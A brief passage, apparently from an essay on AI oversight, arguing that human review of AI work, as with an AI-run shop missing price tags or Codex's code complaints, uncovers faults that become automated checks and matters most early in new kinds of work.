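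Work can move from one row to another after a person has seen it fail. The AI-run shop in San Francisco opened without price tags. After a visitor noticed, it would have been easy to require a tag on every item and check for them with a camera. Engineers at OpenAI turned their complaints about Codex's code into rules that could be checked automatically. Human review is therefore probably most valuable early in a new kind of work, when people are still discovering what can go wrong, and whenever the work changes enough that the old rules no longer cover it. A stronger model might anticipate more of these faults, but someone would have to look at its work to find out whether it had.
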